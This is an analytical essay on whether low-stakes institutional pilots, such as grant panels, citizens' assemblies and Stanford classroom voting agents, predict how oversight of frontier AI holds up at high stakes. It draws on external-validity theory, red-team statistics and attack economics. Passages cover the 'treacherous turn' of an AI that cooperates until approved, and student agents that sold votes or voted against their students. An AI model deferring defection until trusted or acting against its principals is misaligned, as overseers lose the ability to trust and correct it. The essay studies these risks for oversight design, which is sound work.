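# Do Results from Low-Stakes Institutional Experiments Carry Over to High-Stakes AI Oversight?

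## What is being inferred, and from what

An oversight mechanism is a rule or procedure by which one party checks, approves or stops the actions of another. Researchers have proposed audits, votes, review panels and markets as oversight mechanisms for powerful AI systems. Evidence that a mechanism works usually comes from a pilot, a limited trial to help people decide whether to use the mechanism more widely.

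Suppose an online community appoints a panel of nine members to hand out grants of $5,000. Over a year, the panel reads two hundred applications, the members turn up, the money goes to sensible projects, and hardly anybody complains. Someone then proposes a panel of the same design to decide whether an AI company may release its next model, arguing that since the first panel judged grants well, the new one should judge models well too.

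Social scientists would call this a question of external validity. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* uses a standard textbook's definition, the extent to which a causal relationship holds across different people, settings, treatments and outcomes. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) uses nearly the same division (populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts) and observes that few empirical studies analyse external validity explicitly. A pilot's result transfers if it holds in the high-stakes setting it was meant to inform.

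### What changes between the two panels

Stakes are what people can gain or lose through the decisions a mechanism governs, including losses that nobody can reverse. The grants panel works in a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions matters much because the community can correct errors before they do serious harm. A lot changes when the panel moves on to AI models:

- The prize is larger. An applicant who fools the grants panel gains $5,000. A company that gets a model past the release panel gains the revenue from it and perhaps a lead over its rivals, so it could sensibly spend millions on the attempt.
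- Opponents have more skill and more reason to use it. The grants panel meets the odd padded budget. The release panel may meet lawyers, lobbyists and engineers who choose which test results it sees.
- Other people take part. Volunteers who care about the community staff the grants panel, while many of the experts able to judge an AI model have worked for the companies that build them, or would like to.
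- Somebody else runs the mechanism, possibly the party under review.
- Errors are harder to undo. The community can refuse a bad grantee next time. A company cannot call back a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) thousands of strangers have downloaded.

It is easy to overlook who controls the mechanism, because the organisers of a pilot normally want an honest answer. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, but Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that if the labs engage the evaluators and also define the risk thresholds, a favourable report cannot reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government. A similar difficulty arises when a company funds its own overseer, because it could close the overseer by withdrawing the money. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, pays for an Oversight Board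 that reviews its decisions about what users may post. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cites sources who said that Meta had already cut the Board's funding and had told members it might stop paying after 2028. The Board later announced additional funding from Meta.

Higher stakes also increase adversarial pressure, meaning deliberate effort by some party to make a mechanism give a wrong result. A panel that attracts no attackers while it controls nothing valuable will attract them once it controls the release of a model. Most questions of external validity don't involve this kind of response. When doctors carry a treatment from one hospital to another, the patients may differ, but no patient falls ill in a new way because the treatment worked. Recruiting more representative volunteers for the pilot would not reproduce that pressure.

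### Three claims a pilot may support

People who report that a pilot "worked" may mean that the mechanism was usable, in that participants understood the rules, turned up and reached decisions in reasonable time. They may mean that it improved the average decision compared with whatever came before. Or they may mean that its decisions stay good when somebody capable is trying to spoil them. The year of grants is decent evidence of usability. It is evidence of better average decisions only if somebody compared the panel's choices with those of another method. It provides almost no evidence of resistance to attack, since as far as anyone knows nobody attacked.

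*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) gives the example of a study in which participants follow an interactive tutorial and use a software toolkit to explore a dataset. The artificial setting is a small problem if the researchers want to know whether people can operate the toolkit, but a much larger one if they want to know whether the toolkit achieves its purpose in real work.

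A panel can judge well on average and still be vulnerable to attack. Suppose it wrongly approves 2% of bad applications, which is a good record when applications arrive more or less at random. If a company resubmits a bad model with small changes after each refusal, and the panel's errors are independent across attempts, the chance of at least one wrong approval in fifty attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An attacker who can work out which submissions the panel misjudges needs only one attempt, because the 2% rate is an average over applications that nobody selected to exploit the panel's errors.

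Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, found the same split in a real experiment, which he describes in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*. He had AI models recommend how to vote on shareholder proposals, the motions that investors put to a company's annual meeting. The recommendations matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes to a proposal's wording were enough to flip them. A pilot that only compared the models with professionals would have looked successful, even though whoever drafts the proposals could steer the recommendations.

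### From homes and classrooms to AI

In a proposal written with Anthropic's AI model Claude and posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, Will Pearson offers a "fractal governance" hypothesis: patterns of governance that work at a small scale can inform larger ones if suitably adapted. He wants funders to pay for experiments in homes and local communities that would yield lessons for existential risks, including unaligned AI and biological threats. Households could try out zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. They could also test rules that require more disclosure as potential harm rises, or that change in an emergency. For AI, Pearson hopes to find ways to monitor development without exposing companies' intellectual property.

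Some of this might carry over fairly well, since the mathematics of a zero-knowledge proof is the same in a home as in a data centre. But the proof covers only the data fed into it. A teenager who wants to hide coming home late can unplug the door sensor, and a company with billions at stake can train a model on unmonitored computers. A household trial would show whether the family tolerates the system and whether the software runs, but very little about how hard a company would work to get around it.

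Pearson concedes that some patterns will not translate across scales, that early adopters may be unrepresentative, and that nobody has settled what counts as success in such an experiment. He adds that some lessons could take years, that the findings would be hard to connect to existing theory, and that running AI at home takes money and skill. None of the limits he lists concerns an opponent. He budgets $100,000 to $500,000 for networks of home experimenters but only $30,000 to $100,000 for connecting what they learn to larger problems, even though the whole proposal depends on that step.

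Hall's programme is larger and already running. According to Gilson (2026), in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, he launched his lab, Free Systems, in late 2025. It publishes a new piece of research every week, aimed at AI companies and governments as well as academics. The Hoover Institution, which houses the lab jointly with Stanford's business school, lists "governance pilots" among its activities. Hall wants to build what he calls political superintelligence, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 451*, describes as AI tools that help citizens and institutions see reality more clearly, contest power and act more effectively. The plan includes governance agents, which are AI systems that follow politics for a person and may vote on that person's behalf.

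Hall recommends building such agents first where failure is tolerable, and gives shareholder votes, school board meetings and DAO proposals as examples. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a blockchain-based body whose members govern shared funds or software by voting, usually with tradable tokens. In *Experimentocracy*, Evans (2024) thinks DAOs may be the most mature testing ground available for online democracy. Hall has studied DAOs for years. In *What happens when anyone can be your representative*, an article on letting token-holders delegate their votes, he warned that what works in one community might not work in another.

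The settings Hall chose are not always low-stakes. In the essay that recommends shareholder votes as a safe place to fail, he also mentions that JPMorgan is building an AI system to vote $7 trillion in client assets. A shareholder vote can be anything from a classroom exercise to a target worth attacking, depending on how many shares are being voted. The stakes of DAO proposals vary just as widely, and attackers have used DAO votes to empty treasuries.

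Hall's class of thirty Stanford undergraduates is the clearest example of what one of these pilots can deliver. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes two experiments. Before the first, the students voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing how their votes would be used. Each student then spent a class session explaining their political views to a personal agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the instructors checked how often the agent voted as its student had. On average, the agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Two agents matched their students on all ten proposals.

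The result is encouraging about usability, because students with no script invented several ways of teaching an agent in one afternoon. One had the agent pick the questions it expected her to find hardest, and another told it to argue with him. The 62% agreement with students' earlier answers is weak evidence about the quality of decisions. Fifty per cent is the right baseline only if the students' votes split evenly. If two thirds of those votes had been "yes", an agent that ignored its student and always voted "yes" would have scored 67%. Agreement also measures how faithful an agent is to its student, and a faithful agent will copy bad votes as well as good ones.

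The second experiment put the agents into a simulated legislature. Each received a hundred tokens, and they voted on the three proposals that had divided the class most. They could make statements and pay one another for votes, and the software enforced every deal an agent accepted. The students could watch but not intervene. One agent sold its vote on the issue its student cared about least and spent the proceeds on the other two. Another voted against all of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. Many paid for votes that were already going their way.

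The agents may have bribed clumsily because they were weak strategists, or because the tokens bought nothing that mattered to them or their students. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, and only the first would be reassuring about vote-buying in a legislature with real money in it. Hall and his co-instructors rightly do not take comfort from the result. "Incentives shape everything, and made-up tokens shape almost nothing," they write, and they call the design of experiments with binding stakes a central methodological problem for the coming year.

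Findings from the lab reach frontier AI. According to the Hoover Institution, Anthropic used Hall's evaluation of whether models resist authoritarian requests to train and evaluate its Opus 4.8 model. Hall discloses that he earns consulting income from Meta, Forum AI and the crypto arm of the venture firm a16z.

### Larger trials, longer leaps

Home experiments and a single class would persuade few people to hand over control of AI releases, but other advocates reason from bigger trials. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore calls for a worldwide public deliberation on AI that would end in a global citizens' assembly. She points to a 2023 project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and used them to refine a model, whose outputs were less biased in some areas. She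 also cites a Meta forum on harassment in virtual reality that drew nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. She tells Anthropic's chief executive that proof of concept isn't what's missing.

She has a good case for usability, and the refined model is some evidence of better results. But her account of these trials includes no organised attempt to manipulate one, so it doesn't show that such processes would resist attack. Her proposal does give attackers less to gain, because the resulting constitution would have moral weight but no court to enforce it. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* also narrows the inference, by giving assemblies work that suits slow deliberation: setting limits in advance for officials who must act fast, and judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

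Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, who sit on Meta's Oversight Board, come closest to making the inference from grants to model releases. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), they urge frontier AI companies to set up independent bodies that make specific decisions and publish their reasons. The Board has issued more than 200 decisions that bound Meta to leave a post up or take it down, and more than 300 recommendations, of which Meta has adopted roughly 75% in whole or in part, by the Board's own count. Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that content moderation differs from AI governance but consider many of the structural principles "eminently portable", because both problems come down to constraining private power.

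This evidence comes from years of work at a real company and is much stronger than evidence from a classroom. Still, Meta can later restore a post it removed, and few individual posts matter to its profits. The 75% figure would be more informative if we knew how much each recommendation would cost the company, since a company could accept three quarters of the advice it receives and refuse the most expensive quarter. Yoshino and Lemos seem aware of this risk. They ask for irrevocable funding and for members whom the company can remove only for cause, protections that matter most when a decision is expensive.

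### Why run small trials at all

The practical case for small trials is strong. Pearson's home experiments would cost $10,000 to $50,000 each, and whoever runs one can change the rules without asking permission. Hall's class built and ran a new experiment every week, and when an agent acted against its student, the only consequences were some laughter and a lost vote on someone else's shareholder proposal. A mistake in the rules for releasing AI models could do far more harm, which is a good reason to make as many of the mistakes as possible in small trials first.

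Researchers who wait for better evidence may also end up with none. Hall argues that historical data cannot settle how to do something new, and he told Gilson that AI companies change their products too fast for researchers to wait. He wants slower, closely reviewed studies to continue alongside the quick ones. Companies and governments will adopt some mechanism in the meantime, and a design that has held up in a modest trial is more likely to work than one that nobody has tried.

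Small trials can even provide evidence about attacks, provided somebody plays the attacker. Hall exposed a weakness that would matter enormously at $7 trillion just by rewording a shareholder proposal. *Things Are Getting Stranger* describes another Free Systems project, which sealed three AI agents in protected computing environments and made each commit to a forecast before seeing the others' answers. This stopped the agents from copying one another but did not protect them from a poisoned data source that all three relied on. The researcher who built the system found this gap in a demonstration, before anyone had trusted the system with a decision, and has taken it up as the harder problem.

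## What theory says a small trial can establish

A successful staged attack shows that the mechanism has a weakness, but a year-long trial in which nothing goes wrong is much harder to interpret, because its implications depend on assumptions that people seldom state when they report a pilot. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) suggest in *External Validity* that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because listing threats to a study looks prudent, while stating the assumption that would let its result apply elsewhere invites criticism.

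### Reweighting a result for a new setting

Pearl and Bareinboim write the assumptions down. In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of a treatment in every age group. They want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average and nobody has run a trial. If the treatment affects a 60-year-old in New York just as it affects one in Los Angeles, they can take the effect at each age from the trial and weight it by New York's ages:

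effect in New York = sum over all ages of (effect in Los Angeles at that age × share of New Yorkers of that age)

Pearl and Bareinboim call this a transport formula, and it would also work for the grants panel. Suppose the community would fund every application if it had no panel. The panel rejects 90% of bad applications from amateurs and 60% of those from professional grant-writers. If amateurs wrote 90% of the bad applications during the pilot, the panel stopped 87% of bad applications overall. For a programme in which professionals write 80% of the bad applications, the formula predicts that the panel would stop 66%. A funder can calculate that figure without running the second programme, and may not need to know anything more.

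The prediction requires that somebody recorded which applicants were professionals, and that the panel handles professionals equally well in both programmes. Recording something correlated with being a professional may not be enough. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the Los Angeles researchers had recorded language proficiency, which is correlated with age but does not change how anyone responds to the treatment. New Yorkers at a given level of proficiency may be much older than Angelenos at the same level, in which case the effect measured at that level does not carry over. Or the two cities may have the same ages and differ only in how early people become proficient, in which case the original result needs no correction. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using the proficiency data alone, so they also need to know why the cities differ.

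Pearl and Bareinboim record what is known about the trial and target settings in a selection diagram. Its arrows run from causes to effects, and an extra marker points at every variable whose behaviour might differ between the two settings. Leaving a marker off a variable means assuming that it works the same way in both. If markers point at everything, the trial provides no information about the target. For cases in between, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) proves that transport is possible if and only if a certain structure is absent from the diagram, and supplies a procedure that finds the right formula whenever one exists. Drawing the diagram is the hard part, but once it is drawn, the question of whether the result transfers has a definite answer.

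Stakes cause trouble here partly because they often don't vary within a pilot. Egami and Hartman state a condition called overlap, which requires every combination of relevant features found in the target to have had some chance of appearing in the study. Every grant in the pilot was worth $5,000. Predicting how the panel would handle a $20 million decision requires an estimate of the panel's effect at $20 million, and the pilot contains no such decision to reweight. Adding ten thousand more $5,000 grants would only make the estimate for grants of that size more precise.

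The other reason is that opponents respond to the mechanism. Egami and Hartman's formula requires that the treatment not change the features used for reweighting. Age meets this requirement, but the effort companies put into fooling a panel does not, because they make that effort in response to the panel. Pearl and Bareinboim give a medical example of the same problem. If a long trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers will rush to sell products that lower cholesterol, and the distribution of cholesterol in the population will change. Weighting by cholesterol as if it were age then gives the wrong answer. A different formula can give the right answer under further assumptions, but it requires new measurements from the population after the change. For a release panel, those would be measurements of how hard companies push back once the panel controls their releases,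 and nobody can collect them before giving the panel that control.

It is easier to predict whether a mechanism will help or harm than by how much. To predict the direction, Egami and Hartman recommend deliberately varying the setting and assuming that the effect in the target setting lies within the range of effects observed. They apply this to a 2015 experiment by Broockman and Kalla, in which canvassers in Miami held doorstep conversations meant to reduce prejudice against transgender people. Real campaigns involve hostile advertising, so the experimenters later showed participants attack adverts from campaigns elsewhere and asked again about a local anti-discrimination law. In Egami and Hartman's reanalysis, the conversation's estimated effect on support for the law was positive before the adverts, just after them and some weeks later. When they reweighted the sample to resemble all the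 county's voters, the estimates stayed positive but none was statistically significant.

The Miami experimenters put some opposition into their study cheaply, and oversight pilots could copy them. The range assumption is harder to justify for stakes. Suppose trials at $500, $5,000 and $50,000 all show that a panel improves decisions. A $20,000 programme falls inside that range, so the trials are good evidence that the panel would help there. A $20 million programme falls outside it, at 400 times the stakes of the largest trial.

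### What a clean record rules out

Suppose future cases will resemble past ones. A mechanism that fails on each case with probability f, independently of the others, gets through n cases without a failure with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean trials. For large n, that rate is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So 300 clean trials give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the exact requirement for 1% at 299 trials and traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials.

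The grants panel decided two hundred applications. Even if an auditor had confirmed that every decision was right, which would be much stronger evidence than a near absence of complaints, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.5%. That is at most three bad grants a year, or $15,000, which the community can tolerate. To show an error rate below 1 in 100,000, the panel would need 1,500 years at its present pace.

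Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift someone's beliefs. AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests used to test chatbots, has 520 prompts. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers to 1% of such prompts or to 0.5%. If a test of that size finds no harmful answers, they should give the higher rate a probability of only about 7%. If the two candidate rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. A clean test of a given size is therefore weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. This is a problem for high-stakes oversight, where people worry most about harms that are rare and enormous.

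A skilled attacker can test a system much more efficiently than a list of prompts can. Kaur illustrates this with an attack procedure that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once against a system, the odds that the system is unsafe drop ninefold. A passive test looking for a 1-in-1,000 harm would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. This is the formal case for having somebody play the attacker in a pilot. The argument requires some idea of both percentages, because a procedure that also breaks 90% of safe systems provides no evidence when it fails.

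All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and equally likely to fail. Engineers have long used such tests for products so expensive that they can afford only a few runs, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes assuming the same probability of failure on every run as the simple approach. The 3/n bound does not apply to cases submitted by an opponent who searches for ones that a panel misjudges, because those cases are not drawn at random.

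Developers of AI systems can fix or plan for the failures they know about, but they also worry that the next failure may be of a kind they have never seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) bounds the chance that the next session produces a new kind of failure. Naturalists face the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they meet will belong to a species they haven't recorded, and statisticians have had a method for it, the Good-Turing estimator, since 1953. But developers check the results as they go and stop when the estimate looks good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence bound.

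Li and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining a gambler. For any candidate probability u, the gambler bets that new kinds of failure turn up less often than u, winning a little after each session without one and losing more after each session with one. If the true probability is u or higher, these bets don't make money on average, no matter how anyone chooses when to stop. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the true probability is below u. This gives an upper bound on the probability, which a developer can check after every session, stopping the test once the bound drops below a chosen level. On a dataset of real coding-agent sessions, the method gave tighter bounds than a Good-Turing estimate corrected for repeated checking.

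The guarantee assumes that test inputs are drawn independently from the same fixed distribution as the inputs the system will receive in use. Li and colleagues extend it to tests that use a different mix of tasks, provided the developer knows how the mix differs. With a fixed distribution, the chance of encountering a new kind of failure can only fall as testing continues. But once a system is in use, somebody may study it and invent a trick that no tester encountered, which can raise that chance again.

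### When people can correct mistakes

A 1% failure rate is not a serious concern if each failure does little harm and the people in charge can learn from it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a low-stakes setting as one where only average behaviour over long periods matters, with "long" meaning much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

In the formal version, an AI system makes T decisions in a row. The stakes of a single decision, ρ (rho), are the largest possible difference in expected utility between two outputs, assuming the system behaves well afterward. The latency, k, is the delay before learning takes effect, so developers can train the system on everything up to time t before it makes the decision at time t + k. The goal is for total utility to come within O(ρk√T), meaning some constant multiple of ρk√T, of what an aligned model would have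 achieved. An aligned model is one that does what its overseers want.

The total permitted shortfall grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so the permitted shortfall per decision, ρk/√T, keeps shrinking. If ρ = $5,000, k = 10 and the constant is 1, the permitted shortfall after 100 decisions is $5,000 per decision, which is the worst possible result, so the bound is uninformative. After 10,000 decisions it is $500 per decision, and after a million it is $50.

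Retraining makes early errors tolerable because the system learns from the decisions that actually arise, so nobody has to foresee the tricky ones. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while and then adapt. In his proof, Christiano compares the real run with a hypothetical one in which an aligned model makes every decision. He replaces the aligned decisions with the real ones one at a time, and the total loss is the sum of the losses at each replacement. He then only needs to keep that sum small, which is a standard problem in online learning theory. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts the model slightly after each example in the direction that would have reduced its error. It keeps the sum within the required bound if the loss is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so that going downhill always leads to the lowest point.

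Christiano's proof requires convex losses, which neural networks do not have. For neural networks, he argues informally that if training has difficulty finding the best model, this will limit aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. The proof also assumes that someone can score each decision correctly. Some decisions can't be scored correctly until years later, and k keeps growing in the meantime.

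One irreversible decision is enough to make the bound useless. If a single mistake could destroy $1 billion, then ρ is $1 billion. Even with the fastest possible feedback (k = 1), the bound for 10,000 decisions permits a total loss of $100 billion, or a hundred such mistakes. And if the first mistake costs people their control over training, they won't be able to correct the second. Christiano's definition excludes such cases by requiring that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from humans.

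Christiano separates the low-stakes problem from the problem of handling catastrophes because he thinks they need different work. In a low-stakes setting, the main task is to find a good objective and reward the system for meeting it. A pilot with correctable mistakes can likewise show whether feedback steers a mechanism towards good decisions, and if it does, that is real progress on half of the problem. Christiano doesn't think that low stakes make a situation safe, however. Even if every large change had to happen in thousands of small steps, AI could still do enormous damage if people didn't understand the steps.

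His bound applies to a learning algorithm, and nobody has proved anything similar for nine volunteers. But ρ and k are worth estimating for any pilot and for the programme it is meant to inform, that is, how much can be lost on one decision and how many more decisions will go through before anyone notices a mistake. The grants panel loses at most $5,000 at a time and may learn within months that a grantee has wasted the money, while a release panel could lose far more on its first decision.

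### When an attack pays

The failures considered so far mostly happen by chance, but an opponent decides whether to cause one, and that decision depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that an attack succeeds, V what the attacker gains from success, and c the cost of trying. Attacking pays when pV > c, or equivalently when V exceeds the attack threshold, c/p. If p = 0.2 and c = $50,000, the threshold is $250,000. Attacking a $20,000 pilot would cost $50,000 for an expected gain of $4,000, so a sensible attacker would leave it alone. A $20 million programme is 80 times the threshold, and attacking it for the same $50,000 has an expected gain of $4 million.

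What makes this awkward is that the pilot looks the same however weak the mechanism is. Here are three mechanisms, each of which costs $50,000 to attack:

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Attack threshold | $20,000 pilot | $20 million programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about $56,000 | no attack | attacker expects to gain $17.95 million |
| 20% | $250,000 | no attack | attacker expects to gain $3.95 million |
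| 0.1% | $50 million | no attack | attacker expects to lose $30,000 |

Kaur's way of weighing evidence applies here. A quiet pilot is equally probable under all three mechanisms, even if it runs for ten years, so it should not change anybody's opinion about which one they have. Raising the value at stake or paying somebody to attack might help distinguish the mechanisms.

The inequality is crude, and any of its three quantities can change. An attacker who develops a method once and uses it on thirteen decisions worth $20,000 each can expect $52,000, enough to make even the pilot worth attacking. If better tools cut the cost of an attempt to $3,000, the threshold falls to $15,000, which is below the value of the pilot. V can also be much larger than the sum a mechanism controls. In *Trust at Scale*, a study of the economics of cryptocurrencies, Budish (2024) considers attackers who bet on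 a fall in a currency's price and then wreck it. To indicate how much they could make, he cites about $24 billion in open Bitcoin futures contracts on the major crypto exchanges in April 2024. A company might similarly profit if a review panel wrongly blocked its rival's model.

Some people attack systems for amusement or out of principle, and a calculation of profit leaves them out. A pilot in which nobody breaks the mechanism is therefore some evidence that it isn't very weak. If an amateur could break it in an evening, there is a fair chance that one would have.

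### A party that waits

If an attack costs nothing, then by the inequality it is worth attacking the pilot for an expected $4,000. But the attack may expose the method, and the organisers would then fix the weakness before opening the $20 million programme, where the attacker could have expected $4 million. If the programme is sure to go ahead, attacking the pilot makes sense only if it reduces that later expected gain by less than one part in a thousand. A patient attacker therefore leaves the pilot alone and lets its good record persuade the organisers to expand.

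People inside a mechanism can make the same calculation, whether they are contractors, panel members or the company under review. Budish sets out a standard economic model of it. Honest dealing brings a party τ (tau) in every period, cheating brings a single payment b and ends the relationship, and δ (delta) is how much the party values the next period relative to this one. Honesty pays as long as

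b − τ ≤ δτ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to b ≤ τ/(1 − δ). In words, cheating must not bring in more than the whole relationship is worth. If τ is $10,000 and δ is 0.95, the limit is $200,000. A purely selfish contractor will then deal honestly with any number of $20,000 temptations and cheat at the first one worth $20 million, without having become any greedier in between. The limit also drops when the contractor expects the relationship to end soon. At δ = 0.5 it is only $20,000.

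Nick Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for an AI system that cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong enough to do better that way. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that no finite assessment can rule out a party that behaves normally until it has won approval. It also shows that a stricter test alone does not change this, but continued observation can.

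A party that waits to cheat risks missing the large prize, because the organisers may cancel the programme or replace the party first. A party that cares little about the future will take the small prize now. So a long honest record is decent evidence that a party is not an impatient or clumsy cheat. In the model, a pilot's result can also transfer even when everybody is selfish. If the value of the continuing relationship grows as fast as the temptation, a contractor who was honest at $20,000 still has reason to be honest at $20 million. It would therefore help to know what a party stands to lose at each stage, as well as how it has behaved so far.

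### What security costs as the prize grows

Organisers who expect the stakes to rise can pay for more protection. Budish calculates how much more they need for systems like Bitcoin, which keep a shared record of payments without a trusted party. Anonymous participants called miners race to solve a computing puzzle. The winner adds the next block of payments to the record and collects a reward. If two versions of the record compete, the one with more computing work behind it becomes official. Anyone with more computing power than all the honest miners combined can therefore buy something, rewrite the recent record so that the payment disappears, and keep both the goods and the money.

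Budish's argument takes three equations, given here with simplified symbols. Since anybody may become a miner, people keep joining until the cost of mining uses up the reward. If N is the amount of honest computing power, m the cost of running one unit of it for the duration of a block, and R the reward per block, then

N × m = R

For the system to be secure, an attack must cost more than it brings in. An attacker who runs A times the honest computing power for the duration of t blocks pays A × t × N × m, so security requires

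A × t × N × m > V

This is the attack threshold again, with p equal to 1, because an attacker with a majority is certain to succeed eventually. N × m appears in both lines, so we can replace it with R:

R > V/(A × t)

In Budish's base case, the cheapest attack uses about 1.43 times the honest computing power for about 14 blocks, so A × t is roughly 20 and the reward for each block must exceed 5% of what an attacker could gain. A new block arrives every ten minutes, so the rewards over a year must total more than 2,600 times that gain. Protecting against a $1,000 attack therefore costs $2.6 million a year, and protecting against a $1 billion attack costs $2.6 trillion. For a $40 billion attack, the annual cost equals the world's GDP in 2023.

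The cost of protection grows in proportion to the prize, and the spending can never stop, because past computing doesn't protect against an attack today. The base case assumes that the attacker's payments and the wait before sellers release the goods take two hours in total. If they take a week instead, protection against a $1 billion attack is much cheaper, at about $48 billion a year, but the cost is still proportional to the prize. If a pilot protects $20,000 in this way for $1,000 a month, a programme worth $20 million will need $1 million a month, so a design that is affordable in a pilot may be too expensive at full size.

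Nobody has brought Bitcoin down, even though miners have recently earned only about $250,000 per block. On the base-case figures, that protects against attacks worth no more than $5 million, and Bitcoin carries far larger sums. Budish attributes Bitcoin's survival to the specialised chips miners now use, which have no other use. An attack that crashed the currency would make those chips worthless, so an attacker would lose the equipment as well as the running costs. He estimates that this makes security about 2,500 times cheaper. But this saving depends either on the currency collapsing, which would also ruin honest owners and is what a saboteur wants, or on somebody outside the system punishing the attacker.

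Most institutions rely on outside punishment for protection, which Budish considers far cheaper as stakes grow. A bank robber faces guards, police who come to help them, and prison. Bitcoin has only the equivalent of guards, so it needs an enormous number of them. The police can protect many banks as long as robbers don't attack them all at once, and courts deter most crimes without hearing a case. The United States spends about $300 billion a year on police, prisons and courts for all purposes, roughly a ninth of what Budish's base case requires to protect a Bitcoin-like system against a single $1 billion attack. He puts the cost of trust in American finance at no more than 0.1% of the value of transactions.

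With punishment added, an attack pays only if pV exceeds c plus the expected penalty. A 50% chance of a $1 million penalty raises the threshold in the earlier example from $250,000 to $2.75 million. Deterring attacks on the $20 million programme would take an expected penalty of $3.95 million. A court can threaten that much cheaply, because nobody has to pay it if the threat is believable. Reputation and collateral work in a similar way, because a cheat immediately loses a reputation that took years to build or a deposit that cost little to hold. Budish doubts that reputation alone is enough for the largest financial transactions, where the profit from honest dealing is small compared with what a cheat could steal.

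Whether a pilot's security costs would rise steeply with the stakes therefore depends on what protects the mechanism. Budish's first equation assumes that anyone can join anonymously and that competition uses up the reward, so it fits some blockchain organisations far better than it fits a panel of nine named people who could go to prison for taking bribes. If such a panel does well in a pilot and then takes on larger decisions, the same courts can still punish bribery, so its security costs may grow quite slowly.

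But courts can deter only attackers whom they can identify and reach, and they must be independent of them. In Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, participants put down deposits, and the system confiscates the deposits of those who cheat. Budish points out that somebody who controls two thirds of all the deposits can withdraw the money before the penalty takes effect. A company that appoints and pays the panel reviewing its models would have similar control over any penalty the panel tried to impose.

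## Laboratory experiments that raise the payoff

A pilot in which every grant is worth $5,000 can't show how people would decide with more money at stake, so researchers have to vary the amount themselves. In a laboratory, they can keep the task and instructions the same and randomly assign people to play for small or large amounts. This separates the effect of the payoff's size from other differences between a grants panel and a release panel, such as who takes part and who runs the mechanism. Large payoffs are expensive, so several of the experiments with the largest ones took place in Kenya, India and Bangladesh, where the same research budget covers more months of a participant's income.

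### Errors of reasoning

In 1986 the economist Richard Thaler described a common reply to experiments that show people making mistakes: "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right." If the reply is correct, a panel that makes mistakes when awarding small grants would do better when overseeing AI models, because its members would try harder.

*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student answered two questions for no bonus, then two questions of a different type for a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30 or $130). The larger bonus was more than the median participant earned in a month. The researchers randomly assigned one of the two bonuses to each session, so comparing them shows the effect of bonus size. The comparison with no bonus is weaker because every student answered the unpaid questions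 first.

The questions covered four well-known mistakes. One problem concerns a disease that affects 1% of the women screened for it. The test is positive for 80% of women who have the disease and 9.6% of women who don't. The task is to estimate how likely a woman who tests positive is to be ill. Among 10,000 women, 80 are ill and test positive, while about 950 are healthy and test positive, so the answer is roughly 7.8%. Most people answer far too high because they neglect the base rate, which is how common the disease is among the women screened. Anyone who reviews alarms about rare misbehaviour by an AI system has to do the same calculation.

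In another task, participants chose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule held. A third used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, although 10 comes to mind first. The fourth tested anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it.

The students took the large bonus seriously, spending 39% longer on each question than students offered the small one. These are the approximate percentages of correct answers:

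| Task | No bonus | $1.30 | $130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting wrong answer | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, given as percentages | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, given as counts of people | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Card rule, abstract | 12% | 19% | 14% |
| Card rule, about under-age drinking | 53% | 59% | 62% |

The only statistically significant improvement from the small bonus to the large one is in the top row. Anchoring was about as strong under both bonuses. The sample was big enough to rule out gains of more than three or four percentage points on the two abstract problems, but gains of up to 14 or 18 points remain possible on the easier versions.

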